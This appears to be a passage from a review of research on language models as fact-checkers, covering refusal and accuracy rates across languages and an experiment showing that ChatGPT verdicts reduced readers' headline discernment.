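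Outright refusals seem to have become rare. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined some questions that asked them to produce a fact, but no model in the study declined to verify one. In medical question answering, a different task, *HealMed* (2026) tested nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall and 2% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. A model that always answers avoids the coverage problem but must sometimes guess.

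Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% of claims about health. Its error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German to 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian, which is about the same as random guessing. All five models also did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims phrased as opinions. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 64.8% of the former and 78.8% of the latter.

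These gaps may reflect the mix of true and false claims in each language rather than what the models know about each topic or how well they read each language. Fact-checkers in one country may publish almost only false claims, while those in another also confirm true ones, and a model that tends to answer "false" will score higher on the first country's claims. GPT-4o's accuracy is consistent with this explanation, since it was right on 80.5% of claims made after its training data ended but only 72.6% of earlier ones, which it should know more about. Macro-F1 for each language would show how much of the gaps comes from the mix of labels.

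Tuning on the target data can matter more than model size. A study in the *Proceedings of the Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* compared XLM-R, a specialised multilingual model with 270 million parameters, with general models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. On multilingual claims, XLM-R reached a macro-F1 of 57.7%, while the best general model reached 16.9%, partly because the general models favoured the most common labels.

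*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims in English, asking them to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models did poorly on their own and better when researchers supplied selected evidence.

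### Whether a verdict helps the reader

An accurate verifier is useful only if people judge claims better after reading its output. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see no fact-checks, fact-checks by people, or fact-checks by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), or to be able to click to reveal ChatGPT's.

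ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called three of the true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about 13. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones.

| Fact-checks shown | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |
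| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT, on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |

Only human fact-checks produced statistically significant changes, mostly because people believed true headlines 15.6 points more often. Belief in false headlines barely changed. ChatGPT could do little to raise belief in true headlines because it confirmed so few of them. It correctly judged 90% of false headlines, which would score well on a benchmark made up mostly of false claims, but this barely helped readers.

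Belief in the four true headlines that the model labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it labeled "unsure" rose by 9.1. Weighted by the number of headlines, these effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment (0.2 × 12.8 + 0.1 × 9.1). "Unsure" was a reasonable answer for a model that couldn't look anything up, but some readers seem to have taken it as a hint that the headline might be true.

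People who chose to see ChatGPT's verdicts were also 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false. This comparison can't show that the verdicts caused the belief, because people may have clicked on headlines they were already inclined to believe.

ChatGPT's performance on true headlines in 2023 is a poor guide to current systems, which can search the web. In a later survey experiment, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.
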